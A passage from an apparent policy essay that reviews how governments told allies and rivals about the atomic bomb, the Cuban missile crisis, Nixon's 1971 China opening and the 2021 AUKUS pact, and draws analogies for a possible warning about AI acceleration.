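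Hymans thinks that Churchill refused because he did not yet see the bomb as revolutionary and because he valued the partnership with America for its own sake. Other historians think he wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. In a draft of March 1945, Churchill wrote that even six months' delay in disclosure would matter in a "show-down with Russia, or indeed with de Gaulle", the French leader. Hymans attributes the outburst to Churchill's loathing of de Gaulle and notes that Churchill cut the most important passages before sending it. Still, the draft shows that Churchill had at least thought about gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

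Churchill was equally determined to keep France out, though French scientists held important atomic patents. Several of them worked in Canada as part of the British team, and they told the French leader, de Gaulle, about the bomb when he visited Ottawa in July 1944.

### The American debate in 1945

After Roosevelt died in April 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, briefed Truman on the project and set up the Interim Committee to advise him. Its members included Bush and James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that July.

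On May 31 the committee discussed whether to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test, according to the Nuclear Museum. Byrnes objected that if Stalin heard about the bomb even in general terms, he would ask to join the partnership, especially as the United States had already promised to cooperate with Britain. The arrangement with Britain had therefore made it harder to tell the Soviet Union anything. The committee agreed to keep the secret, press ahead with the work and try to improve relations with Moscow.

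*The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005) summarizes a June 6 discussion in which Stimson and Truman planned to inform the Soviets only after a successful test. They would make any nuclear partnership conditional on Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria, whereas Bohr had wanted to use early notice to build trust.

Five days later, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a different case in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that the way the world first learned of the bomb might be of "fateful importance". They believed that only distrust could prevent an agreement to avoid nuclear war, and that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would have trouble persuading anybody that it wanted the weapon abolished. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren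 island to representatives of all the United Nations, the countries allied against Germany and Japan.

They also argued that if agreement was impossible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb for as long as it could, because its rivals would work harder once they knew that such a weapon worked. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw level. Whether or not agreement was possible, they opposed suddenly using the bomb on Japan. But their argument for delay also counts against telling a rival early, so their advice on when to tell rivals depended on how likely an agreement was.

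Four senior scientists advising the Interim Committee, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, saw no alternative to using the bomb. Even so, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, June 16, 1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used, and inviting their suggestions on how to cooperate. This came close to simultaneous notification, with some consultation added, though Britain already knew about the bomb.

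On June 21 the Interim Committee changed its mind and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb at the coming Allied conference. At the same meeting, it recommended ending Britain's right to veto the bomb's use.

Stimson discussed with the British what Truman might tell Stalin, and Bundy and Makins record the plan he described on July 4. If the conference was going well, Truman would say that the United States was developing atomic fission for war, had made good progress, and would soon try to use a weapon. He would add that if the attempt succeeded, the governments would need to discuss how to handle the discovery in the interests of peace. If Stalin asked for details, Truman could decline to give them. Stimson feared that saying nothing to Stalin and then using the weapon soon afterward would harm "the relations of frankness" among the three allies.

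### What Truman told Stalin at Potsdam

The conference opened at Potsdam, outside Berlin, on July 17, the day after the first successful test. Churchill read the full report of the test on July 22 and dropped his opposition to informing the Russians. He now hoped the bomb would strengthen the Western side in the negotiations. Hymans dates Churchill's understanding of the bomb's importance to that day, almost three weeks after Churchill had approved its use.

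On July 24, as the leaders left the conference table, Truman walked over to Stalin. No official record of the conversation has turned up, but the State Department's *Editor's Note* collects four published accounts. Truman wrote that he had "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and that Stalin was glad to hear of it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Byrnes recalled Truman saying afterward that he had also told Stalin of the plan to use it soon. Churchill watched from about five yards away but did not hear the words, and Truman told him that Stalin "never asked a question".

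Truman did not call the weapon atomic or invite Stalin to discuss controlling it in any of these accounts. He could later say that he had given Stalin notice, but he had left out the part of Stimson's plan that might have reassured Stalin.

Stalin almost certainly knew what Truman was talking about, although Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wrote that he did not seem to have any idea. Soviet intelligence had learned of the British work in 1941, and the Soviet Union had its own project by early 1943. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to America with the British team, gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb and reported that a test was imminent. Sharing the work with Britain had therefore helped the secret reach Moscow, though Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was also passing information to the Soviets.

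| Government | How it first learned | First notice from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Its own research | Partner in the project |
| France | French scientists in Canada, July 1944 | Public announcement, August 6, 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Spies, from 1941 | Truman's remark, July 24, 1945 |

Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was at Potsdam, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took the remark as an attempt to gain leverage. They agreed to tell Igor Kurchatov, the scientist leading the Soviet project, to work faster. Zhukov wrote this many years later, so the exact words are doubtful.

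The historian David Holloway, in his book *Stalin and the Bomb*, considers Hiroshima more important than the conversation. Stalin had the intelligence reports before August 1945 but had not fully grasped what the bomb meant for the balance of power. On August 20, two weeks after the attack, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash program. Hiroshima may also have hastened the Soviet attack on Japan. American Heritage notes that Stalin had told Truman on July 17 that his forces would enter the war on August 15, but they attacked on August 8. Soviet troops were already gathering in the Far East, so the bomb probably affected the date of the attack more than the decision to attack.

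It is therefore hard to blame the arms race on how Truman told Stalin about the bomb. The attack gave Stalin a much stronger reason to hurry than Truman's evasive remark did. But the remark did nothing to calm him, and he knew from his spies how much Truman was leaving out.

### The allies-first declaration and Byrnes's reversal

In September 1945, Stimson urged Truman to approach Moscow directly. He warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust. He wanted to discuss the proposal with Britain first but present it as American, because he doubted the Soviets would take an offer from a large group of countries seriously.

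Truman chose a more formal sequence that put allies first. On October 3 he told Congress that he would talk with Britain and Canada before other nations. On November 15, after several days of talks in Washington, he, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. They offered to exchange basic scientific information but said they would withhold details of industrial production until there were enforceable safeguards.

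The Soviet government had no part in the talks, and nobody asked for its view before the terms became public. On November 6, before the talks began, Molotov had publicly warned against using the bomb as an instrument of power politics and promised that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy too. The three leaders were proposing international control, but to Moscow it could look as if the countries that had built the bomb together were setting the terms for everybody else.

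Byrnes then reversed the order. On November 23, without first consulting Ernest Bevin, his British counterpart, he proposed to Molotov that the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers meet in Moscow. Bevin was furious. He thought the meeting was badly prepared and agreed to attend only after it was clear that Byrnes would go without him. Approaching the Soviets first got talks started quickly but caused a quarrel with the ally whose support Byrnes needed in Moscow.

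The conference opened on December 16. Molotov moved atomic energy from the top of the agenda to the bottom, apparently to show that the bomb did not frighten him. Yet the Soviets accepted most of the Western proposal and agreed to sponsor the UN commission. They insisted that it answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The General Assembly created the commission on January 24, 1946.

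The commission failed to agree on a system of control. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), written by an American advisory group, had already warned that international control would require the United States to disclose information not generally known. The formal American plan of June 1946 let the United States keep its bombs until controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first.

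### How Britain lost its place

Britain's privileged position lasted only a year after the war. In October 1945, according to minutes published by the State Department, Navy Secretary James Forrestal worried that the British would use a committee, probably the Combined Policy Committee, to reopen the whole question of the bomb's future. He was inclined to treat the committee as defunct. The following month Truman, Attlee and King signed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation", but in April 1946 Truman told Attlee that this did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant.

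The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, banned sharing most information about nuclear weapons with other countries, including Britain. The arrest that March of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviets, had strengthened support for secrecy. Most members of Congress also did not know about the Quebec Agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's main sponsor, reportedly said years later that there would have been no such act if Congress had seen the agreement.

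After Roosevelt's death, even the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park memorandum, which promised Britain full collaboration after the war. Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the memorandum that a trusted officer had flown out to him. A secret promise to an ally is worth little if the leader who made it dies and the legislature has never heard of it. The same could happen to a private understanding about which country is told first about AI acceleration.

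British leaders concluded that they needed their own bomb. At a meeting in October 1946, Bevin complained about the way Byrnes had talked to him. According to an official who was there, Bevin said, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The government formally decided to build the bomb in January 1947 and tested one in 1952. The American refusal to share gave British leaders a strong additional reason to build it, and meant that Britain had to repeat expensive work its ally had already done. Britain might well have built the bomb anyway, since many British officials thought a great power needed the weapon.

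### Whether earlier disclosure would have helped

Bohr's supporters can argue that Britain and the United States would have lost very little by approaching Stalin early. He already knew about the project, so formal notice would mainly have shown him that Roosevelt and Churchill were willing to discuss it, whereas he learned from their silence that they were not. Stimson partly understood this by the end of 1944, when he told Roosevelt that the Soviets were spying on the project, though he did not think they had learned anything important. An offer to control the bomb would also have looked less like a threat then, before anyone had seen it used.

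Telling Stalin about the bomb earlier probably would not have changed much, mainly because, as Holloway argues, he would still have wanted one of his own. He had started a project during the war, while the United States was supplying his army, and after Hiroshima he was unlikely to leave the weapon in American hands. He was also unlikely to accept Bohr's plan. In a March 1945 memorandum, Bohr wrote that countries would have to open all their large technical projects, civilian and military, to international control, but the Soviet government hid even ordinary economic facts from foreigners. Congress might have balked at such inspections too.

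Holloway's view is more convincing on whether there would have been an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and probably nothing Roosevelt could have said in 1944 would have made Stalin give up the attempt. Bohr's case is stronger on the narrower question of whether the Soviet Union should have been told earlier. By the time the Americans seriously proposed international control, they had used the bomb twice and settled their terms with Britain and Canada. Stalin might have rejected an earlier offer too, but Roosevelt and Churchill would have learned that before Hiroshima, and would have told him almost nothing he didn't already know from his spies.

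## The Cuban missile crisis and allies told hours before the rival

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington. President Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while he chose a response, then announced a naval blockade of the island on television at 7 p.m. on October 22. His government told its main allies between two and thirty hours before the broadcast, and the Soviet ambassador one hour before.

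### Six days of secrecy

An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14, analysts identified them the next day, and Kennedy learned of them on the morning of October 16. He and a small group of advisers then argued for five days about whether to bomb the sites or blockade Cuba. They knew from the start that they also had to decide whom to tell. In a memorandum of October 17, CIA director John McCone listed among the open questions whether to warn the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and whether to notify or consult allies. The memorandum is printed in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*.

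Sherman Kent, a CIA officer who helped brief the allies, wrote in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972) that Moscow was not to learn that the Americans knew about the missiles in Cuba until Kennedy was ready to act. The allies were then to hear his plan before their adversaries did. The State Department's *Paper, October 20* applied the same rule to an air strike, noting that if Washington warned Khrushchev before bombing, it should also send its messages to allies earlier.

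Kennedy kept up his public schedule, then pretended to have a cold so he could abandon a campaign trip. On October 18 he met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, and did not reveal what he knew when Gromyko denied that the Soviet Union was putting offensive weapons in Cuba.

### The timetable

London, Paris and Bonn were five hours ahead of Washington. In Washington time, the briefings went as follows:

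| Who heard | When | Notice before the speech | Consulted or informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ambassador | Before lunch, October 21 | About 30 hours | Asked for his view |
| Harold Macmillan, British prime minister | 7:30 a.m., October 22 | 11½ hours | Informed, with a chance to comment |
| Charles de Gaulle, French president | Noon | 7 hours | Informed |
| Konrad Adenauer, West German chancellor | 2:15 p.m. | 4¾ hours | Informed |
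| John Diefenbaker, Canadian prime minister | 5 p.m. | 2 hours | Informed |
| North Atlantic Council | 5 p.m. | 2 hours | Informed |
| Anatoly Dobrynin, Soviet ambassador | 6 p.m. | 1 hour | Informed |
| Organization of American States | October 23 | Voted the day after the speech | Asked to approve the blockade |

Using normal channels would have let more people in on the secret, so Washington sent envoys and photographs across the Atlantic overnight on a presidential jet. The text of the speech was supposed to reach London before noon so that Macmillan could comment on it. A technical delay held it up until about 7 p.m., which used up most of the time he was supposed to have for a reply. The text came over the private line between the two leaders, and the American embassy had to get its copy from the British. The American ambassador called it "a messy affair" in his diary (Bruce (1962),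 in *Excerpt from Ambassador Bruce’s diary, October 21–25*).

### What Kennedy asked of his European allies

Kennedy came closer to consulting Britain than any other ally. He saw its ambassador, David Ormsby Gore, alone at the White House on Sunday, October 21. In a telegram to London, Ormsby Gore (1962) reported that Kennedy had described two options, an air strike the next morning or an immediate blockade, and asked which was right. Ormsby Gore chose the blockade. He thought that few people outside the United States would consider the missiles serious enough to justify an attack, and that the Soviets might use one as cover for a move against West Berlin. Kennedy said that he and his colleagues had reached the same conclusion.

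It is hard to tell how open the question was. On Monday afternoon Kennedy told his National Security Council that he had given up the idea of an air strike only the previous morning, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). If so, Ormsby Gore was commenting on a decision only a few hours old, and a strong objection might still have reopened it. Kennedy did not suggest to Macmillan that this was possible. *Kennedy private message on Cuba* (1962), sent that night, said that security and speed had required him to make the first decision "on my own responsibility", and promised constant contact from then on.

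Macmillan spent only a few seconds on the photographs and said that Kennedy's word was good enough for him, but he wondered whether it would have been better to confront Khrushchev privately. In his written reply (State Department, *Telegram 222308Z from the White House to Rusk, October 22*), he promised support at the United Nations but warned that a peacetime blockade was hard to defend legally and that Khrushchev might respond by blockading Berlin. Kennedy told the National Security Council that the letter contained the best argument for taking no action. The speech was four hours away, and the letter did not change the plan.

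Macmillan complained to the leader of the British opposition about the short notice, and the opposition leader passed the complaint on. An American official replied that several British intelligence officers had received a formal briefing in Washington on Friday, October 19, but briefing them had not satisfied Macmillan. Kennedy either did not know about the Friday briefing or did not count it, because on Sunday he had assured Ormsby Gore that nobody else outside the American government was being informed.

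Kennedy sent Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, to see de Gaulle. Acheson later said that de Gaulle asked whether he had come to consult or to inform, and that he answered that he had come to inform. In the French record, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), de Gaulle instead remarks that he appreciates the message "even though it is a notification and not a consultation", since Kennedy has already made the decision.

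De Gaulle did not object to the blockade. He said the missiles could only be meant for the United States and that a threatened country normally defends itself. Acheson's candor probably helped, because de Gaulle guarded his own freedom to act alone, and a plain notification did not make France share responsibility for an American choice.

Adenauer approved as soon as he read Kennedy's letter. The State Department's *Telegram 1199 from Bonn, October 22* quotes him as saying, "This comes as no surprise."

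Acheson gave the smaller NATO members two hours' notice at a Council meeting in Paris. Nobody questioned the evidence, but the Belgian representative had heard on the radio that NATO's commander had put all the alliance's forces on alert. He complained sharply that such an order required consultation, and the Dutch representative joined in. Both withdrew their remarks after an American general read out the order, which asked only for greater vigilance. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14* adds that the Belgian moved to adjourn with 20 minutes left to alert his government. Ministers at home therefore had almost no warning. The Belgian foreign minister would have preferred 24 hours' notice, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

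### Canada's delay

Canada had a stronger claim to early notice than most allies because it shared a continent and a joint air defense command with the United States, and the missiles threatened it too. Yet Diefenbaker heard two hours before the speech, last among the four leaders who received a personal envoy. Of the four, he was also the leader Washington most urgently wanted to take military action.

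The envoy, Livingston Merchant, found Diefenbaker harassed and skeptical. The State Department's *Memorandum of conversation between Canadian Prime Minister Diefenbaker and Merchant, October 22* records that Diefenbaker asked why Kennedy had not confronted Gromyko with the evidence and how he could impose a blockade before going to the United Nations. He also suggested that the coming congressional elections had influenced the speech. He objected most strongly to a line in the draft that called a statement by Gromyko "dishonest and dishonorable", and Merchant promised to pass the objection on at once. In the broadcast Kennedy called the statement false instead, so a complaint made two hours beforehand may have changed the wording, though not the policy.

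Diefenbaker softened after he saw the photographs, and Merchant left expecting his support, but Diefenbaker had made no commitment. When Washington asked Canada to raise its forces' alert level, his cabinet debated for two days and agreed only on October 24. Douglas Harkness, the defense minister, had already told Canadian units to prepare, and Canadian ships and aircraft were hunting Soviet submarines under existing agreements with the United States, so the delay did more political than military harm.

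Valour Canada's *Cuban Missile Crisis* attributes Canada's delay in going on alert to the late notice, which Diefenbaker took as a personal slight. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that he disliked Kennedy, wanted an independent foreign policy and feared that an alert might provoke Moscow. A day's warning would not have removed those reasons, but it would have let the cabinet start its argument a day sooner, and an ally that has to act needs more time than one that only has to approve.

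The delay made Diefenbaker look indecisive and worsened a Canadian dispute over nuclear weapons. Harkness resigned over that dispute in February 1963, and the government fell soon afterward.

### What the short gap achieved

At 6 p.m. on October 22, Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave Dobrynin the text of the speech and a letter from Kennedy to Khrushchev, and said he had instructions not to answer questions. Dobrynin's report to Moscow, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), describes Rusk as nervous and records Dobrynin's surprise that neither Rusk nor Kennedy had raised the matter with Gromyko. Macmillan and Diefenbaker had made much the same point that day.

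Their point was serious, because a private approach might have let Khrushchev back down without humiliation. But it would also have given him several days to announce the missiles himself, rush to finish them, or propose a conference on Cuba and Berlin before the allies had agreed on an answer. Macmillan's doubts about the blockade suggest that such a proposal might have divided the allies. By the time Dobrynin saw the speech, Britain had promised support, Adenauer had approved and de Gaulle had said he would not object.

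The Latin American vote followed on October 23. Attorney General Robert Kennedy thought the blockade would be illegal without the approval of the Organization of American States, and approval required fourteen votes. Rusk was less sure, but both men wanted the organization's backing. The members gave it that afternoon, before the blockade took effect. They had real power over its legal basis, but President Kennedy had already announced the blockade to the world, so refusing would have meant publicly abandoning the United States in a confrontation with Moscow.

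The hours of notice probably explain only part of the allies' support. Adenauer and de Gaulle accepted the decision within one meeting, and might have done the same after the speech. Hearing early mainly showed them respect, though it also gave them a little time to prepare for Soviet retaliation. But a longer gap would have been dangerous. If Britain's time is counted from the Friday briefing, the allies together held the secret for about four government-days before Dobrynin heard. At the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.5% per government per day, that gives a 2% chance of a leak. Yet by 3 p.m. on Monday a London newspaper, the *Evening Standard*, had already printed a good deal about the missiles. The minutes do not record where it got the story, and the source may have been an American, but Kennedy had little time left to keep the secret in either case.

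### The secret understanding on the Jupiter missiles

Five days after the speech, Kennedy settled the crisis by telling the Soviets something he hid from most of his allies. The United States had its own nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey and Italy under a NATO program. On October 22, Kennedy wanted every official ready to explain why these were different from the missiles in Cuba. By October 27, Khrushchev was publicly demanding that the United States remove the ones in Turkey as part of a settlement.

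That evening Robert Kennedy invited Dobrynin to his office, where the two "talked alone" (Dobrynin, 1962, *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*). He told Dobrynin that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles in return for a public American pledge not to invade Cuba.

The case for excluding allies is about as strong here as it ever gets, because secrecy made the offer possible. Turkey did not want to lose the missiles, and other allies would have asked whether Washington might someday trade away their defenses too. Macmillan had warned Kennedy on October 22 that letting Khrushchev trade Cuba for gains in Berlin or elsewhere would endanger the alliance's unity. NATO could not have settled such an argument overnight, and on October 27 American officials feared they might be at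 war within days. A leak would also have made it much harder for Kennedy to go through with the trade.

The promise stayed out of public view until the late 1980s, so it did little immediate damage to trust. Adenauer did lose confidence in Washington that winter, but he told de Gaulle in January 1963 that this was because the Americans had failed to notice the missiles in time. The secret distorted what people learned from the crisis. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) describes a Pentagon study whose writers did not know about the exchange and credited the outcome to the threat of force. This became the main lesson for American officials, so allies and later presidents learned that firmness had worked but not what Kennedy had conceded.

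The secret also gave Soviet leaders leverage over the United States, because they could have revealed it at any time and embarrassed the Americans in front of Turkey and the rest of NATO. Kennedy had no way to make them keep quiet, although they did.

A private understanding between Washington and Beijing to slow AI research might tempt a president for the same reasons, but it would be much harder to hide. A handful of people could arrange to remove some aging missiles and call it modernization, whereas a slowdown would need several companies and thousands of employees to cooperate. Allies would also soon notice that new models had stopped appearing.

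### Rival conduct and photographic proof

Kennedy warned his allies about something the Soviet Union had done. Khrushchev already knew about the missiles, so he learned from the advance copy of Kennedy's speech only that the Americans knew too and what they planned to do. A warning about AI acceleration would instead concern American companies. Beijing could learn something new from it about how fast its competitors were moving, and allies might reasonably ask why Washington had not restrained those companies before asking anyone else for help.

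The photographs also helped less directly than it seems, because untrained viewers had to rely on the analysts who interpreted them. Kent points out that such viewers could see little in the pictures of the missile sites except cleared ground and some long objects. Macmillan and de Gaulle were both judging the source. Macmillan barely looked at the pictures, and de Gaulle at first said he needed no evidence because Kennedy would not have sent a man like Acheson to mislead him. An ally shown a graph of AI test scores would similarly depend on whoever interpreted it, and an outside evaluator such as METR could do some of what the photo analysts did in 1962.

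Winning over the public was harder. British newspapers were skeptical on the morning after the speech, and American officials in London released the photographs that evening. In Paris, André Fontaine of *Le Monde* had questioned the evidence in print. He told Kent he was now prepared to believe it because Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had just complained about American flights over Cuba. Castro's complaint confirmed part of the American account. Beijing could not provide similar confirmation of a claim about research inside an American laboratory.

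Kennedy could also time the briefings around a scheduled speech. Each envoy could tell a leader what would happen and at what hour, and no ally had to keep the secret for long. AI acceleration builds up over months without such a deadline, but a state giving the warning could create one by setting the date of a public statement before it contacts anyone.

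## Allies told at the last minute: Japan in 1971 and France in 2021

Kennedy gave his main European allies a few hours' notice of the Cuban blockade, and they supported him. Late notice went worse in two later cases. In July 1971, Japan learned of President Nixon's planned visit to China only minutes before he announced it. In September 2021, France had only hours' notice of a submarine pact that cost it a very large contract. Both cases give some idea of the exclusion cost, which is the trust or cooperation a government loses by telling a partner late or not at all.

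### How Japan heard about Nixon's trip

In 1971 the United States recognized the Nationalist government on Taiwan and had no diplomatic relations with the communist government in Beijing. Japan did the same, largely out of deference to Washington. Koichiro Asakai, a former Japanese ambassador to the United States, used to tell colleagues about a recurring dream, known among diplomats as "Asakai's nightmare", in which the Americans reversed their China policy without informing Japan.

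The historian Michael Schaller writes in *The Nixon "Shocks" and U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations* that Nixon assured Prime Minister Eisaku Sato in October 1970 that he planned no change in China policy and would keep Tokyo "fully informed". Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Sato much the same in Tokyo about a week before Nixon's announcement. Laird later said he had known about the secret approach to Beijing and had told a Japanese defense official shortly before the announcement. That account is hard to reconcile with what he told Sato.

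Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pretended to fall ill in Pakistan so that he could travel secretly to Beijing, where he stayed from July 9 to 11. He and Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, agreed that Nixon would visit and that both governments would publish the same short announcement at the same time. Winston Lord, an aide on the trip, recalls in ChinaFile's *The First American Official to Visit China since 1949* that the two sides haggled for hours over the wording because neither wanted to appear to have asked for the visit. Nixon read the announcement on television on the evening of July 15.

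| Who heard | When |
|---|---|
| China | Agreed the text about four days before the speech |
| Soviet Union | About 45 minutes before |
| Japan | Between 3 and 30 minutes before, depending on the account |
| American ambassador in Tokyo | From the radio, while having a haircut |

The Soviet figure comes from records collected in the Nixon Library's *July 15 1971*. For Japan, Schaller gives three minutes, and Ishimoto (2024), in *Henry Kissinger and Japan*, gives 30. Both could be right, because the news passed through several people. In *Remarks by the Honorable Minoru Kusuda* (1996), Sato's chief secretary recalled that it went from the secretary of state to the Japanese ambassador in Washington, then to the foreign ministry in Tokyo, and finally to Sato's office. Nixon and Sato had agreed in 1969 to install a hot line between their offices, but nobody used it.

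Two rivals, China and the Soviet Union, heard from Washington before its ally Japan did. China had to know first because it was the other party to the deal, but the deal did not require Washington to tell the Soviet Union before it told Japan.

### The American reasons for secrecy

Kissinger explained the secrecy to Nobuhiko Ushiba, the Japanese ambassador, in a conversation recorded in the Office of the Historian's *83. Memorandum of Conversation*. He said that if the news had come out early, domestic pressure might have stopped the visit or raised expectations too high, and that many senior American officials had known no more than Sato. He added that Japanese officials had leaked in the past, though not on major issues, and that he had no private channel to Sato.

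Marshall Green, who ran East Asian affairs at the State Department, did not fault the secrecy, even though the White House had kept the trip from him too. In an account published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, he writes that a leak might have stirred up the Republican right and alarmed Taiwan and Japan. He also describes nearly causing one. When he heard that Kissinger had a stomach complaint and was driving into the Pakistani mountains to rest, he remarked to his staff that Kissinger was probably off on a secret trip to China. Realizing that this might be true, he ran to tell the secretary of state, William Rogers, who turned pale, and Green hurried back to swear his staff to silence. An official who hasn't been told about a confidential AI warning could likewise reveal it by guessing aloud.

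Kusuda called the argument about Japanese leaks an excuse. He thought Nixon could have sent an envoy to ask for Sato's personal cooperation but mainly wanted to avoid a debate with Japan. Some people suspected that Nixon was taking revenge because Sato had secretly promised in 1969 to limit textile exports and had not done so, but Kusuda doubted that this was the main motive. The White House had planned to send U. Alexis Johnson, a senior diplomat and a friend of Sato's, to Tokyo with advance notice, but it canceled the trip for reasons Green never learned.

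The need for secrecy was a good reason not to consult Japan, and even Ushiba accepted it. According to the Office of the Historian's *81. Memorandum for the Record*, he told Johnson that a Japanese prime minister would have had to discuss such a move with his party and cabinet, "with the inevitable leaks".

The risk of a leak is a poor reason for giving Sato only minutes' notice. By July 15 the United States and China had settled the visit, and opponents could not have organized against it in an afternoon. Even if Japan's chance of leaking were 5% per day, ten times the invented rate used earlier, six hours' notice would have carried a risk of only about 1%.

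### The damage in Tokyo

Sato welcomed the announcement in public, but privately told Gough Whitlam, the Australian opposition leader, that he had done everything the Americans asked and "they have let me down". His opponents could now say that he had tied Japan to a policy Washington had dropped without warning.

The damage from the July surprise is hard to isolate because Nixon surprised Japan again a month later. On August 15 he stopped exchanging dollars for gold and imposed a 10% surcharge on imports, which applied to more than 90% of Japan's exports to the United States. The Japanese called the two announcements the "Nixon shocks". Kusuda cites surveys in which the share of Japanese who liked the United States fell from 33% in 1970 to 18% in 1973. The surcharge, a forced rise in the value of the yen and the quarrel over textiles must account for some of that fall. Burr, Chamberlain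 and colleagues (2002), in *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement*, also blame the two shocks together for souring relations "for years to come".

Sato stepped down in July 1972. He had been prime minister for more than seven years and would probably have gone soon anyway, but his standing had suffered, as had that of his preferred successor, Takeo Fukuda. Kakuei Tanaka won the post instead and established diplomatic relations with Beijing that September, which the United States did not do until 1979. By surprising Japan, Washington had lost much of its influence over the country's China policy.

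The alliance survived. In October 1971 Japan voted with the United States to keep a seat for Taiwan at the United Nations, though the effort failed. American bases stayed on Okinawa after the island returned to Japanese rule in May 1972. By January 1972 Kissinger thought the frictions appeared to have "bottomed out", according to the Office of the Historian's *87. Editorial Note*.

American officials also took more care to keep Japan informed. Nixon sent Sato a message of regret, and Kissinger offered Ushiba a private channel and briefed him before returning to Beijing in October. After Nixon's own visit in February 1972, Green flew directly from Shanghai to Tokyo, the first stop on a two-week tour to brief governments across the region. Schaller reports that even Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, eventually told Kissinger to spend more than a day in Tokyo on his trips to Asia, because a brief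 stop after visiting China "isn't very good for their face".

### France and the AUKUS pact

On September 15, 2021, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Australia announced AUKUS, a security pact that would provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Their officials had negotiated it in secret for months. In June, the three leaders had met to discuss it at a summit in Cornwall that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, also attended.

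The pact ended a French project, begun in 2016, to build conventional submarines for Australia. Axios' *France recalls ambassadors from U.S. and Australia over submarine deal* (2021) values the contract at $90 billion, while Michigan Public (2021) puts it at $40 billion. The larger figure is probably in Australian dollars and reflects a later estimate.

France found out only hours before the public announcement, according to the BBC's *Aukus*. It already knew the project was in trouble, because Australian officials had complained for years about cost and delay. But on August 30 French and Australian ministers had issued a joint statement stressing the project's importance. Two days before the announcement, Macron texted the Australian prime minister, Scott Morrison, to ask whether to expect good or bad news.

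Jean-Yves Le Drian, the French foreign minister, called the pact a "stab in the back". On September 17 France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra. The Quint, citing French media, reported that France had never done this with either country. France left its ambassador in London because, Le Drian said, Britain was only the "fifth wheel" of the arrangement.

The dispute soon affected Australia's trade talks with the European Union. Clément Beaune, France's Europe minister, said France could not trust Australia in the negotiations. The EU postponed the round due that October until early 2022. The talks broke down in 2023 over farm exports, so the submarine dispute probably delayed them by several months but did not cause their failure.

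The United States repaired its relations with France fairly quickly. Biden and Macron spoke on September 22 and issued a statement conceding that "open consultations among allies" would have helped. The French ambassador returned to Washington about a week later. When the two presidents met in Rome at the end of October, Biden called the handling of the pact "clumsy".

Australia took more than nine months to repair relations with France. Macron publicly accused Morrison of lying to him, and relations improved only after Morrison lost the May 2022 election. In June the new prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that Australia would pay Naval Group, the French shipbuilder, €555 million in compensation. Macron received him in Paris on July 1.

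In Rome, Biden also said he had believed France had long since been told that its contract was ending. American officials had left it to Australia to tell France. Rogers made a similar mistake in 1971, when he thought Sato had received several hours' notice. A government that relies on somebody else to brief an ally should check that the ally has received the message.

### China's reaction to AUKUS

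The US government said AUKUS was not aimed at any country. Biden had spoken to the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, six days before the announcement, but an American official said Biden had not mentioned the submarines in specific terms.

On September 16 Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the submarine plan "extremely irresponsible" and said it damaged regional peace and intensified the arms race. The Chinese embassy in Washington warned against "exclusionary blocs". *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, predicted that Australians would be among the first Western soldiers to die in the South China Sea. Chinese officials treated the three governments as a hostile bloc, and *Global Times* directed its threat at Australia, the smallest of them. Risks like this make an ally fear entrapment.

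China's reaction to AUKUS is limited evidence of how Beijing would read allied talks about AI. AUKUS involved weapons, and most observers understood it as an effort to counter China, so Chinese officials had little room to misunderstand it. They would also have criticized it publicly whatever they privately thought. But their reaction suggests that keeping a group small will not make it look harmless.

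Excluding allies can also give a rival an opportunity to divide the alliance. Ushiba warned Johnson in July 1971 that one of Beijing's basic aims was to split Japan from the United States. In 2021, Chinese state media emphasized France's anger.

### What caused the offense

Each ally had several grievances, and earlier notice would have removed only some of them.

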